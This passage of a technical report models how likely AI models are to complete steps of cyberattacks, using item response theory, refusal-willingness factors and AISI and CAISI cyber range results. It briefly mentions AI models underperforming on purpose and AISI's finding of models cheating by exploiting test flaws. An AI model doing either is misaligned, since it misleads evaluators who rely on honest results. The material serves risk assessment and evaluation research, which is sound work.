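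Fitted difficulty can also reflect flaws in the test. A broken task that is impossible to complete looks very hard, and a task whose solution was in the models' training data looks easy. Krsteski and Meyer suggest using large gaps between predicted and fitted difficulty to find such tasks. If these tasks stay in the data, the regression is fitted partly to defects that an attack step would not share.

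### Separate abilities for the AI model and the scaffold

Ge and colleagues also divided ability into two parts, one for the AI model (θ_m) and one for the scaffold (θ_s):

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ_m + θ_s − b)))

Different leaderboards rarely test the same combination of AI model and scaffold, but they often share one or the other. The split therefore puts results from several leaderboards on one scale. It also predicts how a new combination will perform, if the fit includes results for that model and that scaffold in other combinations.

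For held-out combinations of this kind, the AUC was 0.93 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.92 on Terminal-Bench, close to the ceilings of 0.95 and 0.94. Using each task's average success rate as the prediction gave AUCs of 0.85 and 0.84. These predictions were easier than those for held-out tasks because the fit included results for every task. Ge and colleagues excluded combinations with an unseen AI model or scaffold because the method gives no ability estimate for either.

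Before a new combination had attempted any SWE-bench Verified task, its predicted ability was off by 0.79 on average. An error of that size turns a 50% probability of success into 31% or 69%. An estimate made without the prediction needed results from about ten randomly chosen tasks to be as accurate, and after about 40 tasks, starting from the prediction no longer helped. An analyst can thus roughly estimate ability from old results and improve the estimate with a short test.

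The scaffold values could help when the analyst working on the attack tree knows the AI model but not the attacker's tools. SWE-agent, an open-source scaffold, has a value of about −0.7, and Terminus KIRA has a value of about 0.7. Moving the same AI model from SWE-agent to Terminus KIRA would raise a 10% chance of success to about 32%. In each round of a simulation, the analyst could draw a scaffold value from a distribution based on the fitted values.

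That distribution would be rough, because 46 of the 72 scaffolds appear only once in the data. If a scaffold appears with only one AI model, the results can't separate the scaffold's contribution to their joint ability from the model's. Scaffolds that appear once with a strong AI model tend to have high values, which may be partly an artefact of this problem.

There is also little evidence that the AI model's and scaffold's abilities should be added. On held-out answers from SWE-bench Verified, adding them gave an AUC of 0.939, while using only the higher ability gave 0.937. The choice of formula matters for predicting an attacker's success, because a better scaffold always helps under addition but helps under the second formula only if its ability exceeds the AI model's. Ge and colleagues add that the two abilities may become harder to separate as developers train AI models alongside specialised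 scaffolds.

### ADeLe: rating what a task demands

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* presents a different way to predict success on untested items. The method, ADeLe (short for annotated demand levels), rates each item on 18 scales. Eleven cover general capabilities such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other people's beliefs, and five cover areas of knowledge. The last two are atypicality (how unusual the item is) and volume, which rises when an item contains many small tasks. A nineteenth rating, unguessability, measures how hard it is to get the answer right by chance.

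Each of the 18 scales runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more. The levels reflect difficulty for people in general. At level 3, for example, a sample of 1,000 people should have more than a 95% chance of including someone who answers correctly. GPT-4o used the written rubrics to rate 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, and the researchers compared its ratings with human ones.

To measure an AI model's ability on one demand scale, the researchers use only the items for which no other demand is rated higher. They plot the share of these items that the AI model answers correctly at each level and fit a falling logistic curve. The ability is the level at which success falls to 50%. METR's curve is similar but uses human working time instead of a rated demand. Unlike ordinary IRT, this method doesn't need other AI models' results, so adding an AI model to the study doesn't change the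 abilities already measured.

The researchers predicted success with a separate random forest, which combines many decision trees, for each of 15 AI models, rather than with these ability curves. They trained each forest on that AI model's results to predict success from the 19 ratings. They compared this method with a random forest that used word embeddings and with a language model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, that they fine-tuned to predict success from the question's text. The table gives averages over the 15 AI models, weighted toward the more accurate ones.

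| Held out | Measure | Demand ratings | Word embeddings | Fine-tuned language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items | AUC | 0.839 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| | ECE | 0.011 | 0.032 | 0.043 |
| Whole tasks | AUC | 0.810 | 0.740 | 0.788 |
| | ECE | 0.022 | 0.047 | 0.075 |
| Whole benchmarks | AUC | 0.747 | 0.480 | 0.692 |
| | ECE | 0.037 | 0.114 | 0.121 |

On held-out benchmarks, predictions from word embeddings ranked items slightly worse than chance, while predictions from the demand ratings remained useful. The demand-based predictions had an expected calibration error of only 0.037. This is direct evidence of how closely the predicted probabilities matched actual success rates, which the coding study lacks.

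The AUC of 0.747 is also more impressive than a similar figure from Ge and colleagues, because it comes from predictions for one AI model at a time, so differences in ability between AI models don't contribute to it.

Results for some models were weaker than the averages. For OpenAI's o1, the most accurate of the 15, the AUC fell from 0.85 on held-out items to 0.71 on held-out benchmarks. For GPT-4o, it fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. The researchers found the larger falls mainly among reasoning models. Today's strongest AI models are reasoning models, so the lower figures are probably the better guide.

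The evidence is again weakest for low probabilities. In the calibration plots for held-out items in the supplement to *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, only two of the 16,108 predictions for o1 were below 10%, compared with 9,350 for Babbage-002, a much older and weaker AI model. The low predictions for Babbage-002 were well calibrated, which is encouraging, but they mostly concern questions that newer AI models find easy. The battery has too few hard items to test low predictions for o1, and the plots do not cover held-out tasks or benchmarks.

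Some of the predictive power also comes from how people write tests. According to the supplement, atypicality, volume and unguessability predict success fairly well by themselves. Unguessability is among the most useful of the 19 ratings because many of the items are multiple-choice, but it would hardly distinguish one attack step from another.

### What each method would need for an attack step

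The methods require different information about the step and about the AI model.

| Method | About the step | About the AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Truong and colleagues | Its text | Test results, or the amount of training computation |
| Ge and colleagues | Instructions, software, tests and a reference solution | Results for the AI model and the scaffold, not necessarily together |
| Krsteski and Meyer | Descriptions of the task, its environment and the available actions | Results on other tasks on the same scale |
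| ADeLe | Text detailed enough to rate on 19 scales | Its answers to the rated items |

Of these inputs, a reference solution is the hardest to find for a real attack step. Ge and colleagues removed each source of information in turn. Without the solution, the AUC of the ratings fell from 0.77 to 0.73 on GSO but hardly changed on Terminal-Bench. With only the instructions, the AUC was 0.71 on GSO, no better than the baseline of treating every task as equally hard. On SWE-bench Verified, the instructions alone gave 0.79, above the baseline of 0.72 but below the 0.85 from all sources together.

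How much of this information exists depends on the step. If the attack uses a published technique against common software, the analyst may have a working example and a copy of the program. If nobody has performed the step, an expert would first have to work out a solution, which is much of the work of building a test. The analyst also can't inspect an unknown victim's network or learn from any set of tests how its defenders will react.

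ADeLe can rate a task without a solution, but its ratings can only reflect what the task description contains. "Gain administrator rights" could mean a routine job on a badly configured server or days of work on a hardened one. The analyst would have to write several specific versions of the step, rate each one and average the predictions, weighted by how common each version is among likely victims. Few of ADeLe's questions require an AI model to act over many steps, and it has no separate value for the scaffold. A predictor trained on these questions might therefore estimate an attack's probability of success poorly, even if the ratings are plausible.

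Retraining the predictors on security tasks would address part of this problem, but few results exist to train on. *Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) combines results from 30 benchmarks for AI agents, with 11,891 tasks. Only 15 of those tasks come from Cybench, and only eight combinations of AI model and scaffold attempted them. A regression trained on the whole collection would learn what makes tasks hard almost entirely from other kinds of work.

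Krsteski and Meyer's results suggest a more limited use. Their predictions were clearly better when the regression had already been trained on tasks from the same benchmark, and they recommend the method for ranking new candidates for an existing set of tests. A risk analyst could do the same by building tests for a sample of the steps in a tree, running several AI models on them, and using the regression to estimate the difficulty of the remaining steps. The regression's errors on held-out tests would be a guide to how wide the uncertainty should be.

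## Safety benchmarks: when one ability number is not enough

An AI model that could complete an attack step may still refuse to try. Most of the fits described so far give each AI model one ability and have no separate variable for refusal. Results from safety benchmarks, which test whether AI models refuse harmful requests and behave well in other ways, suggest that a risk tree needs a separate refusal variable.

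### Eight benchmarks, at least two abilities

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 192 AI models to 5,255 prompts from eight safety benchmarks. An answer scored 1 if it showed the behaviour the benchmark rewards, such as refusing a harmful request, answering a harmless request that looks harmful, or telling the truth.

The researchers fitted two-parameter curves to each benchmark separately, which gave each AI model eight ability estimates. They then used factor analysis to look for a few underlying traits that could explain the correlations among the eight. Across the 134 AI models with complete scores, one trait explained 47% of the variance in these estimates, two explained 69%, and three 77%.

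They named the three traits refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two collections of harmful requests, had a correlation of 0.89. Both had a correlation of about −0.7 with ability on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. An AI model can therefore do better on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, and worse on OR-Bench-Hard, by refusing more requests of every kind. Refusal strictness had almost no correlation with truthfulness but a correlation of 0.65 with contextual harm.

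The 77% describes differences between AI models' abilities, not the accuracy of predictions for single answers. The number of traits is also uncertain, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues regard only "at least two" as robust. The third trait, contextual harm, is based on two benchmarks, AdvBench and Health-ORSC. They are the only two that score replies by searching for matching text, so this trait may partly reflect the scoring method.

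Multidimensional IRT estimates several abilities directly from the answers. With two abilities, the formula is:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + d)))

Here a₁ and a₂ set how much the item depends on each ability, and d sets how easy it is. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also fitted this kind of formula and again found that one dimension was too few.

### Able or willing

For a risk tree, the most important distinction is between what an AI model can do and what it will agree to do. *BenchMIRT* (2026), from Ai2, a research institute that develops open AI models, describes a multidimensional fit to the results of 100 open-weight AI models on 16 benchmarks. The fit produced two main dimensions, general reasoning and safety, even though the researchers did not label the benchmarks by type.

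One of the 16 benchmarks, WMDP, tests for dangerous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. AI models with stronger general reasoning had more of this knowledge, but the link between this knowledge and the safety dimension was not statistically significant. An analyst therefore could not have used these models' refusal rates to judge how much dangerous knowledge they had.

Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, draw the same distinction on conceptual grounds. In their account, a capability is a disposition whose expression varies with the demands of the task, such as the number of steps in an exploit, while the expression of a propensity varies with incentives, such as whether the request seems justified, the user seems malicious or anyone seems to be watching. They also criticise IRT for inferring difficulty from patterns of success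 without first establishing what makes a task hard.

A response matrix can hide whether an AI model refused a hacking task or tried and failed, because the cell holds a 0 in both cases. More generally, a model that underperforms on purpose would get an ability estimate that is too low.

### A two-factor version of the event

When an AI model works alone, the analyst can split the event in two:

P(step succeeds) = P(AI model agrees) × P(AI model succeeds, given that it agrees)

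The second factor is the usual curve, with ability θ and difficulty b. The first can have a curve of its own, with a willingness w for the AI model and a threshold r for the request:

P(step succeeds) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(w − r))) × 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The slope k sets how sharply agreement rises with willingness. Suppose the AI model agrees 30% of the time and, when it agrees, succeeds 68% of the time, so the step's probability is 0.20. If θ rises by 2 and a = 1.5, the success rate after agreeing rises to 98%, but the step's probability rises only to 0.29. The step's probability cannot exceed the probability that the model agrees, a limit that the standard IRT formulas lack.

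The multidimensional formula above instead adds the abilities together, so high capability can make up for low willingness. If the probability also started at 0.20, the same rise in θ would take it to 0.84. An analyst who wants refusal to block an attack should therefore multiply the two probabilities instead of adding the two traits inside one curve.

Willingness also links the steps of an attack. The three-step attack in the worked example succeeds with probability 0.20 when θ = 0.5. If the AI model helps with all three steps 30% of the time and refuses them all otherwise, the probability falls to 0.06. If it has a separate 30% chance of helping at each step, the probability falls to about 0.005. Real behaviour may lie between these two cases, so a simulation should draw w once per round, as it does θ.

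If the analyst doesn't know which AI model the attacker will use, ability and willingness may be correlated. Suppose a strong AI model agrees to 10% of requests and succeeds on 90% of those it agrees to, while a weak one agrees to 50% and succeeds on 30% of those. If the attacker is equally likely to use either, the probability that the model agrees and succeeds is 0.12, but multiplying the average willingness by the average success rate gives 0.18.

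Some evidence points to such a pattern. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal*, analysed HarmBench results for 81 AI models. Closed models, which users reach through a company's service, had an average score of 0.78, compared with 0.51 for open-weight models. The strongest models are mostly closed, so an attacker may have to choose between a more able model and a more willing one.

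When a human asks the AI model for help with the step and the model refuses, the human is only as likely to succeed as they would be alone. In the earlier example, a novice succeeds 5% of the time alone and 15% of the time with help. If the model complies 30% of the time, the novice succeeds 8% of the time, and the uplift falls from 10 percentage points to 3.

These formulas require an estimate of the model's willingness to comply in the attacker's situation, but safety benchmarks measure something narrower. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recorded one reply to each prompt, whereas an attacker may ask again. A reply that counts as compliance may also be useless to the attacker, so estimating the second factor requires results from tasks that test whether the model actually succeeded.

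### Tendencies that can be too strong

Greater willingness to help raises the chance of a harmful outcome, so a rising curve suits this tendency. Other tendencies can reduce performance when they are too strong or too weak. An AI model that takes too many risks may set off an alarm during an attack, while one that takes too few may stop and ask for approval.

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, replace the rising curve with a hill. Each item has a lower limit l and an upper limit u, and success is likely when the AI model's propensity θ lies between them:

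P(success) = A × 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − l))) × 1 / (1 + e^(−a(u − θ)))

The constant A scales the peak to 100%, and the slope a is larger for narrower intervals. If the upper limit is infinite, the second curve equals 1 and the formula becomes the ordinary two-parameter curve, so capability is a special case of this formula.

In their example, an AI model chooses between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option is worth the most on average, at $15. A reckless model picks the $500 gamble and a very cautious one picks the certain $10, so both fail. The limits for success on the risk-aversion scale are −3 and 1. With a slope of 1.65, the probability of success is 100% at a risk aversion of −1, 54% at 1, and 17% at both −4 and 2. If the AI models in a study were spread evenly around −1, a rising curve fitted to their results would come out flat, and an analyst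 might wrongly conclude that risk aversion had no effect.

In the experiments, system prompts pushed AI models towards one extreme or the other on four propensities, including risk aversion and the habit of answering without the necessary knowledge. In most cases, the measured propensity followed the prompt closely, with a correlation of at least 0.9. A risk tree should therefore use the AI model's propensity under the attacker's instructions, which may differ from its default.

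Propensities have so far added only a little predictive power. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues predicted success on six benchmarks not designed to measure propensities, using ADeLe's ratings of task demands with and without ratings for three propensities. Adding the propensities raised the AUC by 0.0015 on held-out items, which could easily be chance, and by 0.019 when a whole benchmark was held out. The researchers expect larger effects on long tasks and in social settings, where an AI model has more decisions to make, but have not tested this.

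*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides rating guides for 28 propensities, with 8,376 test items written by an AI model. A second AI model rated the range of propensity levels that would lead to the right choice on each item. Its range matched the intended one exactly for 30.5% of items and came within one level at both ends for 83%. The researchers have not yet used the battery to estimate any AI system's propensities, so an analyst can use it to measure these variables but can't yet take values for a tree from it.

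### Tasks that need every skill

One ability number can also be inadequate for measuring capability alone, when a task needs several distinct skills. In *Position*, Jo and Wilson (2026) argue that every evaluation assumes a theory of what capability is, and that evaluators should state it. Averaging scores treats capability as average performance on a set of questions, while IRT treats it as one or more hidden quantities that make success more likely.

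Among the alternatives they describe are cognitive diagnostic models, a family of statistical models from educational testing. These replace the continuous ability with a list of skills that a test-taker either has or lacks. In the version for tasks that need every listed skill, the probability of success is:

- 1 − s if the AI model has all the required skills, where s is the chance of a slip
- g if it lacks any of them, where g is the chance of succeeding by a guess or shortcut

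Another version requires only one of the listed skills, which suits tasks that can be solved in several ways. The two versions resemble the AND and OR gates of a fault tree, but they combine skills within a step instead of combining steps.

Suppose one AI model can program but can't read a certain foreign language, and another can read the language but can't program. Let s = 10% and g = 5%. On a test with equal numbers of programming and reading questions, each has an expected score of 47.5%. If they get the same score, a one-parameter IRT fit gives them the same ability estimate. The table compares the predictions for three attack steps, assuming that the programming and reading steps are like the test questions.

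| Prediction | Programming step | Reading step | Step that needs both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills, for the AI model that can program | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| Skills, for the AI model that can read the language | 5% | 90% | 5% |
| One-parameter IRT, for either AI model | 47.5% | 47.5% | 23% |

The IRT predictions for the first two steps are right on average across the two AI models but wrong by more than 40 percentage points for each one. The analyst gets the 23% by multiplying the probabilities of the combined step's two parts, assuming that nobody has tested the combined step itself. If many AI models had already attempted it, a steep two-parameter curve could fit it well, with a low probability for models that have only one of the skills and a high probability for models that have both.

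A two-dimensional IRT fit would distinguish the two AI models, but excellent programming could still make up for not knowing the language. The skills formula rules this out. Its drawback is that it treats skills as all or nothing, which they rarely are. Jo and Wilson allowed degrees of mastery when they applied the approach to seven open AI models.

The analyst must also decide in advance which skills each task needs, and the resulting estimates depend on that choice. In the same experiment, Jo and Wilson compared the diagnostic approach with a network of linked skills that included world knowledge. The network gave markedly higher estimates of social reasoning from the same answers, because it allowed for some failures being due to missing knowledge instead. They conclude that no theory is best for every purpose. The experiment does not show which theory would better predict success on a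 new attack step.

### When one dimension predicts well

The argument for a single ability number is that AI models' skills usually rise together. Few AI models program brilliantly but can't read a major language. In Ai2's fit, the general-reasoning dimension correlated at 0.67 to 0.97 with scores on all six reasoning benchmarks, which covered mathematics, science and following instructions. Jo and Wilson cite work suggesting that language models have a single general factor of intelligence. In the WILD data, extra dimensions helped little when each new AI model had answered only 16 items.

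Even on safety benchmarks, adding ability dimensions can improve the prediction of each answer only slightly. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues held out whole AI models and calculated the probability of their answers under fits with one to four dimensions. The geometric mean of the probability given to the actual answer, over about 677,000 answers, was 66% with one dimension, 67% with two and 68% with three or four. The statistical evidence for a second dimension is overwhelming because there are so many answers, but most individual predictions barely change.

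Stewart and colleagues found a larger gain from separate abilities on HarmBench, where they held out a random 20% of the answers. The best fit with one ability had a Brier score of 0.096, compared with 0.078 for a fit with separate abilities for direct requests, requests with added context and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. Much of the gain came from the copyright items, which probably depend on what an AI model has memorised as well as on whether it refuses. Without those items, a two-parameter fit scored 0.089 with one ability and 0.085 with two.

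These results support starting with one ability for the technical steps and a separate variable for willingness. More capability dimensions are worth adding if AI models with the same θ differ consistently on certain kinds of step and enough models have attempted those steps to estimate the extra parameters.

### New settings and new AI models

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn in their online summary of *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) that their item parameters come from one group of AI models. New settings and future AI models will need their own calibration and validation. An analyst therefore can't assume that a refusal item's difficulty in this study will hold for next year's AI models, or for the same request inside a long task with tools.

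Differences between developers are one reason to be cautious about using a single ability score. Stewart and colleagues compared OpenAI and Anthropic models with similar overall refusal ability and found that the two groups still differed on 13 of 398 HarmBench items. When they estimated a separate ability for each of the three types of request, only one such item remained. The drop is consistent with the single score having mixed several behaviours, but Stewart and colleagues note that the separate abilities may also have absorbed real differences between developers.

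An AI model's behaviour can also change while its name stays the same. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues retested one online service after two months and found that its scored results differed on 33.6% of the truthfulness items, compared with about 2% expected from ordinary variation. A developer can also change refusal behaviour without renaming the model, so an analyst should repeat the willingness tests whenever the service changes, even if the estimate of technical ability is still sound.

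## The UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests: single tasks and whole attack chains

The probability that an AI model working alone completes an attack step is the chance that it agrees to try, multiplied by the chance that it then succeeds. Some of the best public evidence on the chance of success comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new AI models. Refusals have little effect on AISI's main cyber results, partly because it runs some tests with the developers' safeguards switched off.

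AISI uses two kinds of cyber test. Its narrow suite consists of separate tasks, each requiring the AI model to find and exploit a weakness in a small, self-contained system. Its cyber ranges are simulated company networks in which the AI model must carry out a whole attack. A narrow task resembles a single basic event in a risk tree, and a range resembles a long chain of them. An analyst can therefore use the two sets of results to check whether performance on single tasks predicts performance on whole attacks.

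### The narrow suite and its time horizon

The full suite has 96 tasks. AISI uses 70 of them for comparisons with older AI models and sorts these by the experience a person would need. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, 18 of the 70 suit a technical person who is new to security, and 8 need an expert with ten or more years of practice.

Each task also has an associated time, which is how long a human expert needs to complete it. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, uses these times to calculate time horizons as METR does for software. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. The paper reports the 80% horizon. AISI stopped each attempt after 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments that an AI model reads and writes.

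Claude Sonnet 4.5 has an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. AISI spells out what this means with unusual care. The figure is an estimate for its own testing setup, with 2.5 million tokens per task, and it applies to other tasks only "so long as they are similar to those in our narrow cyber suite". Written as a conditional probability, it is:

P(success | Claude Sonnet 4.5, AISI's setup, 2.5 million tokens, a similar task of 16 expert minutes) = 0.8

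This is almost what a risk tree needs, and every condition to the right of the bar matters. An analyst who keeps only the AI model's name and the 16 minutes leaves out the scaffold, the budget and the kind of task.

The figure is also a single point on a curve, so the analyst needs the slope too to get a probability for a longer step. With a slope of 0.6, like METR's curve for Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.5 would complete a one-hour task 64% of the time and a four-hour task 44% of the time. With a slope of 1, the probabilities would be 52% and 21%.

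AISI is mainly interested in the trend. In February 2026 it estimated that the 80% horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. With any one AI model left out, the estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This is a useful check on the trend, but testing the success probabilities would require predicting results on tasks left out of the fit.

### An earlier fit to offensive tasks

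Peters, a software engineer, fitted such curves to hacking tasks before AISI did, in the July 2025 paper *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*. The paper explicitly used the two-parameter IRT formula, with human time in place of difficulty, and covered 552 tasks from five benchmarks. The best AI models of the time had a 50% horizon of six minutes, and the horizon was doubling about every five months.

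The result is now of historical interest, and Peters called the work a rough research note. Each AI model attempted each task once. Nearly two-thirds of the tasks were terminal commands that take a person less than about four minutes, and all the long tasks came from hacking competitions. Only Cybench had real human times, and Peters estimated most of the others with help from an AI model. Each attempt at a competition task ended after 15 or 25 tool uses, very few by current standards.

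Peters then planned a larger study with repeated runs and times from a security professional. Lyptus Research, a group that grew out of Peters's work, later tested ten professionals. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex at about three hours with two million tokens. That is thirty times the six minutes estimated in 2025. The AI models were less than a year newer, and at the 5.7-month doubling time Lyptus found, ten months of progress would explain only about a threefold rise. Most of the rest probably comes from different tasks, human times and budgets. An analyst who relied on the six-minute estimate in 2025 would have assigned far too low a probability to a model completing an hour-long step.

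### When an AI model solves every task

The narrow suite can measure little further improvement in the strongest models. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. By May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with the token cap. GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt with the cap, and the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the cap. Few of these six tasks have measured human completion times.

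A small example shows what a perfect record does to an ability estimate. Suppose six tasks all have difficulty 0 and a slope of 1, and an AI model solves each of them once. The probability of this record is:

P(six successes) = [1 / (1 + e^(−θ))]⁶

The probability that an AI model solves all six is 47% at an ability of 2, 90% at an ability of 4 and 99% at an ability of 6. Because this probability keeps rising with ability, a perfect record gives only a lower limit on the model's ability. A model with an ability below about 0.4 would solve all six less than 5% of the time.

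Adding a prior makes the estimate finite. The table shows how much the choice of prior affects the predicted success on two harder steps. Every row uses a normal prior for θ with mean 0, and only the standard deviation differs.

| Standard deviation of the prior | Step with difficulty 2 | Step with difficulty 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 8% |
| 2 | 61% | 25% |
| 4 | 81% | 54% |

The prediction for the hardest step varies almost sevenfold depending on the prior. The six successes are about four times as probable under the widest prior as under the narrowest, which is too little evidence to choose a prior.

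A second problem with time horizons is that estimating one requires tasks long enough for success to start falling. AISI notes that its tasks are too short to show how sharply the newest AI models lose reliability as tasks get longer. If a fitted curve gives 97% success at 12 hours, the 80% horizon is about 97 hours with a slope of 1 and about 390 hours with a slope of 0.6, and there is no horizon if success does not fall with length.

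AISI ran into both problems in its May analysis. The error bars for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 extend far upwards, and without the token cap AISI could not calculate horizons for the newest models. It keeps the cap and a simple scaffold partly so that models fail often enough for their horizons to be measured. This is sensible for comparing AI models over time, but it means that a risk tree using the published horizons relies on results from models whose performance AISI has deliberately limited.

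Saturation matters less when the step in the tree closely resembles tasks the AI model has solved. Six successes on six different tasks would be unlikely if the model's average success rate on tasks of that kind were below about 61%, so the analyst can use a range of about 61% to 100% without fitting a curve. Saturation is a bigger problem for steps harder than anything in the suite.

Some recorded successes may also come from cheating. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If an AI model passes a task by exploiting a flaw in the test, the response matrix still holds a 1, and the task looks easier than the step it represents.

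### Whole attacks

"The Last Ones" is a range with 32 sequential steps across about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. The attack starts after the intruder has gained access to the network, so in an event tree it belongs after the first branch.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that Mythos Preview was the first AI model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer checkpoint, meaning a version from later in the model's development, then finished it in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. The newer checkpoint was also the first AI model to complete "Cooling Tower", a range built around industrial equipment, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

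Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. Six successes are compatible with a true rate from about 26% to 88%, and three with a rate from about 7% to 65%. The true rates of the two Mythos Preview checkpoints may therefore be closer together than 60% and 30%.

In a risk tree, a completion rate gives a lower bound on the probability of each required step. If an AI model completes the range in 60% of attempts, it gets past each required step in at least 60% of them, however the steps depend on one another. Estimating the completion rate from the step probabilities is much harder. If all 32 steps were independent and equally likely to succeed, a completion rate of 60% would need a success rate of 98.4% per step, and a completion rate of 30% would need 96.3%. An error of about two percentage points in the step probabilities is therefore enough to halve the estimated completion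 rate, and few of the fits in earlier sections are that accurate.

The analyst also can't use the average score on a test suite as the probability of completing each step. In April, Mythos Preview solved 73% of expert-level tasks in the narrow suite. Using 0.73 for each of the range's 32 steps gives a 0.004% chance of completing the range, yet the model completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. Most steps of an attack are evidently much easier than an expert-level task.

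### Where the attempts end

If every step carried the same risk of failure, the average number of steps completed would determine how often an AI model should finish the whole chain. The table compares this predicted rate with the actual one. The figures for the leading US models and for Kimi K3, an AI model from the Chinese company Moonshot, come from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), which tested Kimi K3 jointly with AISI in July.

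| AI model | Average steps completed, of 32 | Completions expected from equal risks | Actual completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 22% | 0 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 25% | 1 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | 22 | 46% | 3 of 10 |
| Most capable US models, July | 28.5 | 80% | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

Every row has fewer completions than equal risks would produce, though each has too few attempts to be strong evidence on its own. The likely explanation is that attempts get well into the attack and then stop at a few hard steps or run out of tokens. AISI stops each run at 100 million tokens and found that performance was still improving at that point. If the AI model instead had good and bad runs, there would be more completions than equal risks would produce, because the good runs would finish and the bad ones would stop early.

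An analyst building a risk tree should therefore find the few steps where attempts stop and focus most of the testing on them, because an average over all the steps would hide them.

CAISI's results on ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks about weaknesses in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, show the same thing on a smaller scale. The benchmark records which of several milestones an AI model reaches on the way to a fully working exploit. Kimi K3 scored 32% overall but reached the last milestone on none of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models reached it on an average of 20. An AI model can therefore get a respectable score from partial progress without ever completing the step, though zero successes in 41 tasks is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%.

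### Do separate tasks predict the chain?

If one number captured a model's ability, two AI models with equal results on the narrow tasks should get equally far on a range. The closest thing to a test of this is AISI's study of open-weight models, published in July 2026. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on the narrow tasks at all four levels of difficulty. On "The Last Ones", it kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled, and its overall result matched that of the older Opus 4.5.

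The gap was larger for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which matched Opus 4.5 on the narrow tasks but did worse than the weaker Sonnet 4.5 on the range. Estimating the probability of completing the whole attack from the narrow tasks alone would have given too high a figure for both open-weight models.

Different token budgets don't seem to explain why the open-weight models fall behind on the ranges. Narrow tasks were capped at 2.5 million tokens and range attempts at 100 million, but when AISI repeated the narrow comparison with the full suite and 50 million tokens per task, each open-weight model still matched the same closed models. The open-weight models may instead lack a skill that a particular later step needs, or they may be worse at keeping a plan going over many hours. AISI says the step counts can't distinguish between these two explanations, and it treats the range comparison as weaker evidence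 because there are so few ranges.

A missing skill affects one step in the tree, and the analyst can correct that step's probability. A weakness at long work affects every late step, so the analyst would need to add a second ability for the AI model, perhaps one that matters more the longer the attack has lasted. Evaluators could tell the two explanations apart by starting the AI model at step 12 with everything the first 11 steps would have provided. If it still fails, it probably lacks the skill.

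Separate tasks are more useful for ranking AI models. CAISI found the same order on ExploitBench and on the range, with GLM-5.2 below Kimi K3 and both well below the leading US models. CAISI also uses a method inspired by IRT to combine results from several benchmarks into one ability scale. A rise of 400 points on this scale multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, which takes a 10% chance of success to 53%. An analyst could use a model's score on this scale as θ, but would still have to estimate the difficulty of each step on the same scale. Kimi K3's score is less certain than the others' because it comes from ExploitBench alone.

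*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports both kinds of result for a newer AI model. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of 22 separate challenges (91%) at least once, and succeeded 59% of the time on average in scenarios that require a full attack. The 91% cannot be compared directly with the 59% average, because it counts a challenge as solved even if the model succeeded in only one of several attempts.

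In Irregular's third set of tests, on real software and hardware, the difficulty labels did not always match how hard the challenges were for two AI models. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the challenges labelled easy, 30% of those labelled medium and 39% of those labelled hard. The older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14%, 15% and 17% respectively. Neither model solved any in the top category. An analyst who used the labels in place of fitted difficulties would therefore have put some steps below the top category in the wrong order.

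### What earlier steps hand over

A single task usually comes with information about where to look, which an AI model in a real attack has to find for itself. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of such information using 15 real web applications and 8 simulated company networks. Given almost no information, GPT-5.5 with the Codex scaffold solved 16.1% of the tasks on web applications and 31.7% of those inside a network. With more concrete hints, it solved 33.0% and 46.3%.

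The hints raised the log-odds of success by about 0.9 for web applications and 0.6 inside a network. The same step can therefore be harder or easier depending on how much the attacker already knows. To match a test to a branch of an event tree, an analyst has to compare the attacker's starting information as well as its access.

### Budget as part of the condition

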